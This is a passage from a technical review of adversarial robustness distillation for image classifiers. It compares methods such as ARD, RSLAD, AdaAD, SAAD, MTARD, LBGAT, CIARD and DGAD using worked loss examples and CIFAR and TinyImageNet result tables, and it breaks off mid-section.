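The target changes considerably depending on whether the teacher sees the clean or the attacked image. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog and car are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) on a clean image and (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) after an attack, and the student's are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) on the attacked image. The training loss is 0.21 under ARD and RSLAD, which use the teacher's output on the clean image, but only 0.02 under AdaAD, which uses its output on the attacked one. ARD and RSLAD therefore train the student to keep its output the same under attack. AdaAD's target changes with the image, much like the target in SCORE, but uses the teacher's output in place of the unknown true probabilities.

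AdaAD's attack is slow because every step requires a gradient through the teacher as well as the student. On Lee and Chung's hardware, training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 would take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD or IAD, and nearly seven days with AdaAD.

The ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD losses can also include a term on clean images. Lee and Chung omit it from their comparison. They report that earlier work usually set its weight to zero too, because it reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy.

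### The ceiling on clean accuracy

The table below gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 student distilled from either of two teachers. Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-20 is moderately robust, and the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues leads RobustBench.

| | Chen and Lee: clean | Chen and Lee: AutoAttack | Bartoldson: clean | Bartoldson: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 86.03% | 57.71% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
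| ARD student | 85.57% | 48.78% | 84.63% | 41.66% |
| IAD student | 84.64% | 48.67% | 84.43% | 41.80% |
| RSLAD student | 84.12% | 50.58% | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| AdaAD student | 85.10% | 52.43% | 85.07% | 44.55% |

Without a teacher, the same network reached 84.27% clean and 40.85% AutoAttack accuracy with standard adversarial training, and 82.70% and 46.46% with TRADES. The first teacher made the student much more robust than either, at about the same clean accuracy or better. Part of that gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting. The network trained with standard adversarial training scored 42.34% under a 20-step PGD attack, whereas Rice and colleagues got 53.3% from a ResNet-18 by stopping training early. The RSLAD and AdaAD students scored 54.68% and 56.57%, so their advantage over a baseline with early stopping would probably be a few points rather than ten.

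Clean accuracy hardly changed. Every student of the first teacher scored below that teacher's 86.03%, the RSLAD student by 1.9 points. This is expected from the losses, because the student trains only on attacked images and its targets come from a network that lost clean accuracy in its own adversarial training.

A more accurate robust teacher doesn't solve the problem. The second teacher is 7.7 points more accurate on clean images than the first, yet the RSLAD student gained only 0.16 points and the other three lost a little. The teacher's accuracy limits the student when the two are close, but when the teacher is much more accurate, the student's size and what it trains on seem to limit it instead.

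A student can exceed its teacher's clean accuracy. When Lee and Chung added a term that matches the student to the teacher on clean images, a ResNet-18 reached 88.19% clean accuracy, compared with the teacher's 87.50%, but the term lowered the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 40.78%.

A robust teacher trained on outside data can substantially raise a student's clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a small network reached 45.71% clean and 10.91% AutoAttack accuracy with standard adversarial training, 53.18% and 21.42% with RSLAD, and 57.26% and 22.11% with AdaAD. The teacher was Wang and colleagues' network, which has 65.19% clean accuracy and was trained on images from a generator that had been trained on all of ImageNet. Its soft labels could have passed on some of what it learned from those images.

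### Why the most robust teacher gave the weaker student

The second teacher in the table is 16 points more robust than the first, but its students are six to eight points less robust. All four are less robust than the TRADES network, which had no teacher. Zi and colleagues had already noticed that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's strength up to a point, then declines. They called this robust saturation, and the usual explanation is that a small student can't imitate a much larger teacher.

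To test that explanation, Lee and Chung distilled 15 RobustBench networks into a ResNet-18, using the four methods above and two others. They called a teacher effective if its students' average AutoAttack accuracy was more than three points above the TRADES figure of 46.46%, and ineffective if it was more than three points below. Three teachers were effective, three were ineffective, and nine fell in between. The table lists seven of the 15, each labelled with the first author's name, as on RobustBench. Its last column is explained below.

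| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Students' average | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 19.9% |
| Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 46.40% | 36.6% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 67.7% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 14.9% |
| Carmon, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% | 48.50% | 64.5% |
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98.1% |
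| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 36.9% |

The teacher's size explains little of this. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of weights, but their students differ by 6.5 points. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as the student, but the student does worse with it than with no teacher. The teacher that produces the best student is the second least robust of the 15.

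The ineffective teachers are more confident than the effective ones. They assign almost all probability to the true class even on images attacked against the student, so their soft labels are nearly the same as the true labels. Their students then overfit. Under RSLAD, robust test accuracy fell from its peak by 5.4 points with the Bartoldson teacher and 7.0 points with the Gowal teacher, but by 0.2 points or less with the Rebuffi and Chen teachers.

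Lee and Chung also varied the confidence of a single teacher, the Rebuffi network, by mixing its soft labels with growing shares of the true label. They trained students on different halves of the data and measured how much the students' outputs under attack disagreed, which they call adversarial variance. This variance rose steadily with the share of the true label. Because the teacher stayed the same, this is better evidence that confidence does harm than a comparison between different teachers.

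### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

A teacher's certainty on the student's attacked images could mean that the student's attacks simply don't affect it. Lee and Chung measure this image by image. Let $x'_S$ be the image attacked against the student and $x'_T$ the same image attacked against the teacher. The image is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$KL\big(f_T(x'_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; KL\big(f_T(x'_S)\,\|\,f_T(x'_T)\big),$$

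that is, if the student's attack leaves the teacher's output closer to what the teacher's own worst attack produces than to its clean output.

Suppose the teacher outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on a clean image and (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) under an attack on the teacher. If an attack on the student changes the teacher's output to (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the KL divergence of this new output is 0.65 from the clean output and 0.05 from the attacked one, so the image is transferable. If the teacher's output only changes to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the divergences are 0.004 and 0.47, and the image isn't transferable. In the second case the attack succeeds against the student, but the teacher's label contains almost no sign that the image is difficult.

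The published figures for all 15 teachers give a correlation of about 0.94 between the share of transferable images and the students' average AutoAttack accuracy. The correlation with the teacher's own robustness is about −0.33.

Lee and Chung regard the lack of transferable images as a central cause of failed distillation. The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the share depends on the student as well as the teacher and changes with training. With the Bartoldson teacher, 4,839 of the 50,000 training images (9.7%) were transferable after 90 passes through the data, while the figure in the table is 19.9%. When they continued training from that point on different subsets, they got the following results:

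| Images used after pass 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Only transferable | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |
| Only non-transferable | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |

Using a tenth of the images made the student nearly as robust as using the whole set. But removing the supposedly harmful images did not make the student more robust, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

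### Weighting the images

Since discarding images is wasteful, Lee and Chung weight them instead. Their method, SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation), multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's attacked image:

$$L_{\text{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(f_T(x'_i)\big)\, L_i$$

In the example above, the transferable image has an entropy of 0.75 and the other 0.15, so the first counts about five times as much. Entropy is a fair but inexact substitute for the transferability test, which would require a separate attack on the teacher for every image. In one test, a transferable image had higher entropy than a non-transferable one about 77% of the time.

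The loss $L_i$ combines AdaAD with IGDM, an add-on that trains the student's output to change under attack as the teacher's does. Down-weighting the confident images discards information about clean accuracy, since the teacher usually classifies those images correctly. A variant, SAAD-C, therefore adds a term that trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, with most weight on the images that SAAD down-weights. The results below are for a ResNet-18 student with the ineffective Gowal teacher. Weight averaging means averaging the network's weights over the later part of training and using the result.

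| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD with IGDM | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| AdaAD with IGDM and weight averaging | 86.09% | 48.18% |
| SAAD | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | 86.39% | 49.72% |

In the paper's main comparison, SAAD, which includes weight averaging, gains 5.6 points over methods that lack it. Compared with the second row, it gains 2.2 points but loses 2.4 points in clean accuracy. SAAD-C modestly improves the trade-off, beating the second row on both measures, by 0.3 and 1.5 points.

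SAAD's AutoAttack accuracy was 2.8 points higher than that of AdaAD with IGDM on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points higher on TinyImageNet. The baseline again did not use weight averaging. Adding the weights to the older methods made their students more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points for ARD, 2.1 for RSLAD and 0.9 for AdaAD.

Someone who can choose the teacher gains more from a better teacher than from SAAD. With Chen and Lee's WideResNet-34-20 as the teacher, AdaAD alone reached 52.43% AutoAttack accuracy, two points more than SAAD reached with either ineffective teacher. SAAD scored 52.69% with the same WideResNet-34-20 teacher, 0.14 points above AdaAD with IGDM. Lee and Chung present SAAD as a safe default for people who can't choose their teacher or don't know how good it is.

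### Images that a small network never learns

Confident teachers do harm, but the 2025 paper doesn't explain why a confident and usually correct label should be worse than an uncertain one. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung trace the harm to particular training images. For each of four architectures they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, covering six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods were standard adversarial training and TRADES, and the other four were distillation from different teachers. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy, before overfitting set in, and counted the images that all 60 models failed to classify robustly:

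| Architecture | Never learned by any of the 60 | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

They call these images robustly unlearnable. Larger networks learn most of the images that ResNet-18 can't, so most of them can't be mislabelled or damaged. A network that learns an image robustly uses some feature that survives the attack, and ResNet-18 presumably can't represent that feature.

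The number also depends on the training method. Among the WideResNet-34-10 models, all ten runs of standard adversarial training failed on 2,608 images, while all ten runs of distillation from a Chen and Lee teacher failed on 9,682. This teacher is one of the most effective, so good distillation seems to leave more of the difficult images unlearned. It is therefore slightly misleading to call images "unlearnable" based on one method, though less so if they fail under all six.

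### Confident labels and memorised noise

Lee and Chung prove what effect such images can have in an artificial setting. Each example consists of several patches. One patch holds a signal that gives the label, +1 or −1, and the others hold random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature $u$ that the student can learn. In a few it is another feature $v$, and the student is built so that it cannot detect $v$. There are two possible teachers. Both are robust and confident on the $u$ examples, but on the $v$ examples one is confident and correct while the other gives each label a probability of one half.

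The argument depends on the gradient of the distillation loss. Let $m$ be the student's margin, which is positive when its answer is right, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ the probability it gives to the correct label, and $q$ the probability the teacher gives to that label. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - q.$$

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The student learns $u$ early. Its margins on the $u$ examples grow, $\sigma(m)$ approaches $q$, and their gradients fade.
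2. On a $v$ example the student has no signal to use, so its margin stays near 0 and $\sigma(m)$ near one half.
3. If the teacher is uncertain, $q$ is one half and the gradient is close to zero. The example has almost no effect on the weights.
4. If the teacher is confident, $q$ is close to 1 and the gradient is about −0.5. It stays there until the student finds some other way to raise the margin.
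5. The only other material in the example is its noise. The student's weights align with the noise patches of that one example, which lowers the training loss but says nothing about any other example.
6. At test time, an attacker can add a disturbance along the memorised noise direction and overpower the student's response to $u$.

The theorem concerns new examples of the easy kind, those with feature $u$. The student learns $u$ from either teacher, but its robust error on these examples tends to zero with the uncertain teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one. A few $v$ examples are enough to cause this difference. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds for a limited number of training steps, but this is more steps than a student of the confident teacher needs to memorise the noise.

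A true label has the same effect as a confident teacher, because it sets $q$ to exactly 1. Lee and Chung prove that standard adversarial training fails in the same way when $v$ examples are present and succeeds when they are absent. Under these assumptions, robust overfitting comes from the examples that the student can't represent.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the student cannot detect $v$ at all, that the confident teacher is almost perfectly certain, and that the attack used in training cannot alter the noise patches. It also covers only robust error on $u$ examples. A student that ignores the $v$ examples cannot classify new ones, with or without an attack, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an uncertain teacher to raise clean accuracy.

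The predicted pattern appears on real images. Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, then trained ResNet-18 students on them. Robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images grew under standard adversarial training and under distillation from a confident Gowal teacher, but it stayed stable under distillation from a Chen and Lee teacher. With the Chen and Lee teacher, the student's robust accuracy on its training images also levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student doesn't fit the difficult images.

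### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The theory suggests a way to test a teacher before distillation. Training 60 models to find the unlearnable images would take too much compute, so Lee and Chung instead use the images that a single network, trained with standard adversarial training, misclassifies when it performs best. They attack these images with ten-step PGD and average the entropy of the candidate teacher's outputs. Across a collection of public robust models, they report that the student's robust accuracy correlated strongly and positively with this entropy, but negatively with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy.

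For a closer comparison, two teachers were distilled into students with five methods: ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.303 nats.

| Average over five methods | Gowal teacher, WideResNet-70-16 | Chen and Lee teacher, WideResNet-34-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
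| Fall in PGD accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

An entropy of 0.059 means the teacher gives one class about 99% probability, while an entropy of 1.882 is roughly equivalent to an even spread over six or seven classes. Changing the teacher moved AutoAttack accuracy by 9.9 points on average, while the best and worst of the five methods with the Chen and Lee teacher differed by only 4.1 points.

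Early stopping would have closed part of this gap. Adding the drop in accuracy to the final figures gives peak PGD accuracies of 49.7% and 55.5%, a difference of 5.8 points, compared with 12.5 at the end of training. The two networks also differ in size, training data and training method, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to entropy alone. Chen and Lee trained their network with a form of distillation, which may be why its outputs are so soft.

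Entropy has a practical advantage over the share of transferable images as a criterion for selecting a teacher, because a user can measure it without first training a student. A user could also soften a confident teacher's outputs by raising the temperature, which is how B-MTARD later matches the entropies of two teachers, but a higher temperature flattens the outputs for easy images as well as difficult ones.

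None of this improves clean accuracy much. The two teachers' students differ by 0.8 points on clean images. All ten student averages lie between 84.1% and 85.7%, while an ordinary network reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10.

### A robust teacher for certified networks

If robust teachers leave clean accuracy low, an ordinary teacher might be an alternative. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested this for certified robustness, which is a stricter kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verification program proves that no permitted disturbance changes the answer. Unlike an AutoAttack figure, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

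Networks that allow such proofs pay for them heavily in clean accuracy. Their training uses interval bounds. Starting from the permitted range of every pixel value, the program computes layer by layer a range that each number inside the network can't leave. The training loss then penalises the worst output consistent with those ranges. De Palma starts from CC-IBP, a method that blends these bounds with the outputs for an attacked image, and adds a distillation term:

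$$\sum_i \max\left\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\right\}$$

Here $t_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the teacher's last hidden layer for the clean image, and $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ are the lower and upper ends of the student's blended range for the same unit. If the teacher's value is 1.5 and the student's range runs from 1 to 3, the unit contributes 2.25. To lower the term, training has to bring the student's whole range close to the teacher's value. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained with ordinary adversarial training.

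| Dataset and limit | Clean: CC-IBP | Clean: with teacher | Certified: CC-IBP | Certified: with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Both measures rose in every row, although the certified gain at 8/255 is within the margin of error. De Palma chose settings and teachers by their results on the evaluation images, which is common in this field but may slightly overstate the gains. The teachers are much harder to certify than their students. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the teacher had a certified accuracy of 1.2% and its student 64.4%. The gap was smallest on TinyImageNet, where the teacher had 17.4% and the student 32.6%. The teachers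 had no certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or on the reduced ImageNet. Most of the student's certified accuracy must therefore come from its own training loss.

A more accurate teacher did not produce a better student here either. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher with 50.90% clean accuracy produced a student with 43.03% clean and 26.09% certified accuracy. A teacher with the same architecture as the student and 47.18% clean accuracy produced a student with 44.08% clean and 27.40% certified accuracy. The ResNet-18 had trained for fewer epochs, so architecture may not explain the difference.

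Ordinary teachers produced students with worse combinations of clean and certified accuracy than adversarially trained teachers did, and De Palma concludes that the teacher's robustness is essential to the method. The teacher receives only clean images, on which an ordinary network is more accurate, so an ordinary teacher's weakness under attack can't directly spoil the targets. The more likely reason is that a small disturbance can reverse its internal features, and a student whose features must stay within narrow ranges can't reproduce them. The experiment replaced the robust teacher with an ordinary one and did not test using both together.

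## Distillation from a clean and a robust teacher

A student can learn from a clean teacher and a robust teacher at once, using each teacher for the images that teacher handles well. Zhao, Yu and colleagues proposed this method, called multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation (MTARD), in their 2022 paper *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*.

### Which teacher labels which image

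For CIFAR-10, the clean teacher is a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, has 84.91% clean accuracy and 55.30% under the same attack. The clean and robust teachers for CIFAR-100 differ more in clean accuracy, at 76.65% and 60.96%. The students are small networks, a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet-V2.

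Let $f_C$, $f_R$ and $f_S$ be the output probabilities of the clean teacher, the robust teacher and the student, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the attacked one. With fixed weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; (1-\alpha)\, KL\big(f_C(x)\,\|\,f_S(x)\big) + \alpha\, KL\big(f_R(x')\,\|\,f_S(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{x'} CE\big(y, f_S(x')\big),$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the robust teacher. One training step runs as follows:

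1. Attack the student. Ten-step PGD looks for the image that most raises the student's cross-entropy with the true label. Neither teacher takes part.
2. Give the original image to the clean teacher and the student. If the teacher's probabilities for cat, dog and car are (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and the student's are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the clean loss is 0.094.
3. Give the attacked image to the robust teacher and the student. If they answer (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), the robust loss is 0.021.
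4. Add the two losses with their weights. At α = 0.5 the total is 0.058.
5. Compute the gradient of the total and update the student. Both teachers stay as they are.

MTARD has almost the same form as RSLAD with its optional term on clean images. RSLAD gives the original image to a single robust teacher, while MTARD gives the original image to a clean teacher and the attacked image to a robust one. Unlike RSLAD, MTARD uses the true labels to generate the attack, but it does not use them in the training loss.

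With ordinary training, the ResNet-18 student reaches 94.57% on CIFAR-10 and the MobileNet-V2 student 93.35%, both above the clean teacher's 93.18%. The clean teacher therefore contributes soft labels for clean images, and the true labels might work about as well. Zhao and colleagues consider true labels a poor way to recover clean accuracy, but their ablation has no student that learns from true labels on the original images and from the robust teacher on the attacked ones. It therefore can't separate the clean teacher's contribution from the effect of adding clean images back into training.

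The ablation includes a two-teacher student with both weights fixed at 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report its results only in plots and call them poor. They attribute this to one teacher dominating the other, and their final method adjusts the weights during training.

### Why the teachers conflict

A robust network should respond similarly to the original and the attacked image, but the two teachers ask for different responses. Take two classes, with the clean teacher giving (0.99, 0.01) for the original image and the robust teacher (0.60, 0.40) for the attacked one. In the limiting case, the student must give exactly the same output $q$ for both. With weight $w$ on the clean teacher, training then minimises

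$$J(q) = w\, KL(p^C \,\|\, q) + (1-w)\, KL(p^R \,\|\, q).$$

Each divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$, and the student can't change the first sum. Collecting the rest gives

$$J(q) = \text{constant} - \sum_i m_i \log q_i, \qquad m_i = w\, p^C_i + (1-w)\, p^R_i.$$

The remaining sum is the cross-entropy between $m$ and $q$, which equals the entropy of $m$ plus $KL(m\,\|\,q)$ and is smallest when $q = m$. The best single output is the weighted mean of the two soft labels, which at equal weights is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795 for the first class. The student then matches neither teacher, and training cannot reduce the loss below 0.143.

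A real student may respond differently to the two images, and how differently decides how much of the conflict is left. The gap between the clean teacher's two logits is 4.6, and the robust teacher's gap is 0.4. The student can satisfy both only if its own gap changes by 4.2 between two nearly identical images. With a tighter cap on that change, the best outputs at equal weights are:

| Largest change in the student's logit gap | Output for the original | Output for the attacked image | Remaining loss |
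|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.717 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.934 | 0.656 | 0.023 |
| 4.2 | 0.990 | 0.600 | 0 |

In every row the student still classifies both images correctly, so here the conflict only lowers its confidence. The conflict can also lower accuracy when the robust teacher is wrong. Suppose the robust teacher outputs (0.30, 0.70) for the attacked image. In the limiting case, equal weights give the correct class a probability of 0.645, but a weight of 0.8 on the robust teacher gives it only 0.438. The student then misclassifies the original image too, although the clean teacher classified it correctly.

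A clean teacher can make a real student less robust. The student can approach the target of 0.99 on the original image by using faint patterns that an attack reverses, and a larger clean weight encourages this. The limiting case omits this effect because it assumes that the student's output never changes within the perturbation limit, so no attack within that limit can succeed, whatever the student's targets.

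MTARD and its successor B-MTARD control this mixture with weights and temperatures. The weights set each teacher's share. In the first example, a weight of 0.8 on the clean teacher raises the mean to 0.912, and a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 0.678. Temperatures change the soft labels before they are mixed. Dividing the clean teacher's logits by 2 lowers its 0.99 to 0.91 and the equally weighted mean to 0.754. B-MTARD uses temperatures to make the entropies of the teachers' outputs more similar.

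The best single output for the student depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues print the student as the first argument. Taken literally, that order makes the best output the geometric mean of the two soft labels, rescaled to sum to one. The result is 0.924 instead of 0.795, much closer to the confident teacher.

### Other ways to divide the work

Several other methods treat clean and attacked images differently. They differ in what they transfer, and to which image:

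| Method | Target for the original image | Target for the attacked image | Guides that change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTARD | clean teacher's soft label | robust teacher's soft label | none |
| LBGAT | none | a clean model's logits for the original | clean model |
| CIARD | clean teacher's soft label | robust teacher's soft label, plus a push away from the clean teacher's errors | robust teacher |
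| DGAD | robust teacher's corrected soft label, if the teacher misclassifies the original | robust teacher's corrected soft label, for all other images | none |
| Double Distillation | clean teacher's soft label | robust teacher's soft label and features | none |
| Joint Distillation | clean teacher's soft label and features | robust teacher's soft label and features | none |

LBGAT is older than MTARD and has no robust teacher at all. In this method, from Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, a clean model sees the original image, the robust model sees the attacked one, and training pulls their logits together. With $z_C$ and $z_S$ for the two sets of logits, the loss is

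$$\min_{\theta,\,\theta_C} \; \big\|z_S(x') - z_C(x)\big\|^2 + CE\big(y, f_C(x)\big),$$

where the squared error is averaged over the classes. If the clean model's logits are (4, 1, 0) and the robust model's are (2, 2, 0), the squared error is 5/3, or about 1.67. Its gradient reaches both networks. It moves the robust model towards (4, 1, 0) and the clean model towards (2, 2, 0), while the cross-entropy term keeps the clean model accurate. The clean model thus gives up some of what the robust one can't follow. After training, the user keeps only the robust model.

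The robust model has one target per image, so two teachers can't give it conflicting targets as they can in MTARD. It also never trains on original images. Cui and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because the attacked image is the worst case in the original's neighbourhood, and learning to classify it correctly also makes the model classify the original correctly.

They also tried a clean model that they trained beforehand and then froze. The robust model is a WideResNet-34-10 in each case, and the attack is a 20-step PGD with a limit of 0.031:

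| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
| Frozen clean model | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| Clean model trained jointly | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

Both versions had higher clean accuracy and robustness than standard adversarial training. The frozen teachers gave higher clean accuracy and the jointly trained teacher gave more robustness, which would be expected if joint training makes the targets easier to match. But the frozen teachers were two large networks and the jointly trained teacher was a ResNet-18, so the differences could also come from the choice of network.

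LBGAT also improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness when robustness is measured with AutoAttack. With the training settings of TRADES but without its consistency term, LBGAT reached 70.03% clean and 27.05% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.50% and 26.87% for TRADES, a gain of 13.5 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher, and AutoAttack accuracy was again slightly higher (52.86% against 52.64%). An ordinary WideResNet-34-10 has 78.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so LBGAT is still 8.7 points below it.

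Cui and colleagues tested some of the design choices separately. On CIFAR-10, adding the true-label loss for the robust model lowered its PGD accuracy from 57.55% to 55.50% and barely changed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, letting the two models share their convolution layers, with separate batch normalization as in AdvProp, lowered clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. The method therefore seems to need two separate networks, at least during training.

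### Retraining the robust teacher

In CIARD (cyclic iterative adversarial robustness distillation), published in 2025, the robust teacher is the one that keeps learning. Lu, Pang and colleagues, in *CIARD*, start from MTARD's pair of teachers and train the student with three terms:

$$L = \alpha\, KL\big(f_S(x), f_C(x)\big) + \beta\, KL\big(f_S(x'), f_R(x')\big) - \lambda\, \text{Push}\big(f_S(x'), f_C(x')\big)$$

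The attack looks for the image on which the student and the clean teacher differ most. Both teachers stay frozen for the first 50 of 300 passes through the data. After that, the robust teacher also trains on the attacked images with their true labels, at a low learning rate of 0.00001.

The robust teacher is retrained because Lu and colleagues found that its accuracy on the attacked images fell as the student improved. A frozen network can't get worse, so the attacks must have changed, because images that fool a better student also fool the teacher more often. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Lee and Chung's students became more robust when their attacks disrupted the teacher's predictions, and retraining on true labels could reduce that benefit.

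In the ablation, retraining mostly helped clean accuracy. The student is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 87.76% | 53.84% |
| Robust teacher retrained | 88.63% | 54.03% |
| Robust teacher retrained, with the push term | 88.86% | 54.54% |

Together, the two additions raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.7 points. In the main comparison, CIARD's ResNet-18 was 0.7 points ahead of B-MTARD's on clean CIFAR-10 images and level with it under PGD. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.65 points ahead on clean images and 0.45 points behind under PGD. The main paper gives no AutoAttack figures, and its Square Attack uses only 100 queries per image, so these small differences still need testing with stronger attacks.

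### When a teacher is wrong

CIARD's push term rewards the student for moving its output away from the clean teacher's on attacked images that the clean teacher misclassifies. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and car, and for an attacked cat the clean teacher gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the student (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). Ignoring CIARD's temperature of 4, the KL divergence from student to teacher is 0.84. If the student moves to (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the divergence rises to 1.16 and the loss falls, as intended. But moving to (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) raises the divergence to 1.76. The push term therefore rewards the student for lowering its probability for dog even when it raises its probability for car instead, and only the robust teacher's term favours the right class. That may be why the push term adds so little in the ablation.

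A more direct remedy is to correct the label. Park and Min (2024), in *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, do this with a single robust teacher. Their method, DGAD, uses the teacher's own mistakes to decide which version of an image the student sees:

- If the teacher misclassifies the original image, the student learns from the original only.
- If the teacher classifies it correctly, the student learns from an attacked version, generated as in AdaAD.

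Wherever the teacher still prefers a wrong class, DGAD swaps its probability with that of the correct one. A soft label of (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) for a cat becomes (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Writing $\hat f_R$ for the corrected labels, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{KL\big(f_S(x), \hat f_R(x)\big)}_{\text{teacher wrong on } x} + \underbrace{KL\big(f_S(x'), \hat f_R(x')\big)}_{\text{teacher right on } x} + \beta\, \big\|f_S(x) - f_S(x')\big\|_2.$$

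The last term applies to all images and keeps the student's two outputs close. Without it, the student might learn one behaviour for the images it was given clean and another for those it was given attacked.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that has 87.20% clean accuracy, the parts contributed as follows:

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
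| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| Images divided by the teacher's mistakes | 86.92% | 50.82% |
| Also with labels swapped on original images | 87.81% | 50.26% |
| All parts | 87.58% | 50.63% |

Dividing the images improved robustness, while correcting the labels of the original images improved clean accuracy but somewhat reduced robustness. The full method beat AdaAD by 0.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.6 points in AutoAttack accuracy, and the student was slightly more accurate than its teacher on clean images. Without a clean teacher, the student also came within a quarter of a point of the 87.36% clean accuracy that MTARD reported for the same architecture. High clean accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence for using two teachers, though the comparison doesn't prove that the second teacher is unnecessary, because the robust teachers differ.

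DGAD's advantage over AdaAD depended on the student and the dataset. It was largest for a MobileNet-V2 student with a WideResNet-34-20 teacher, at 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 3.4 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet, DGAD gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.2 points under AutoAttack, although Park and Min describe it as the best method there on both clean and adversarial examples.

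### Adding intermediate features

A soft label condenses a teacher's computation into a few probabilities. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) also transfers hidden-layer activations. It extends Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), which uses one robust teacher, by adding a clean teacher in two ways.

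In IBD, the student matches the robust teacher's hidden features on attacked images. The teacher and the student have different layers, so a table of learned weights $a_{ij}$ sets how strongly teacher layer $i$ guides student layer $j$. With $\phi$ for the features, after a transformation that makes them comparable, the feature loss for a robust teacher is

$$F_R(x') = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\, \big(\phi^R_i(x') - \phi^S_j(x')\big)^2.$$

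Double Distillation keeps this term and takes the soft labels for original images from the clean teacher:

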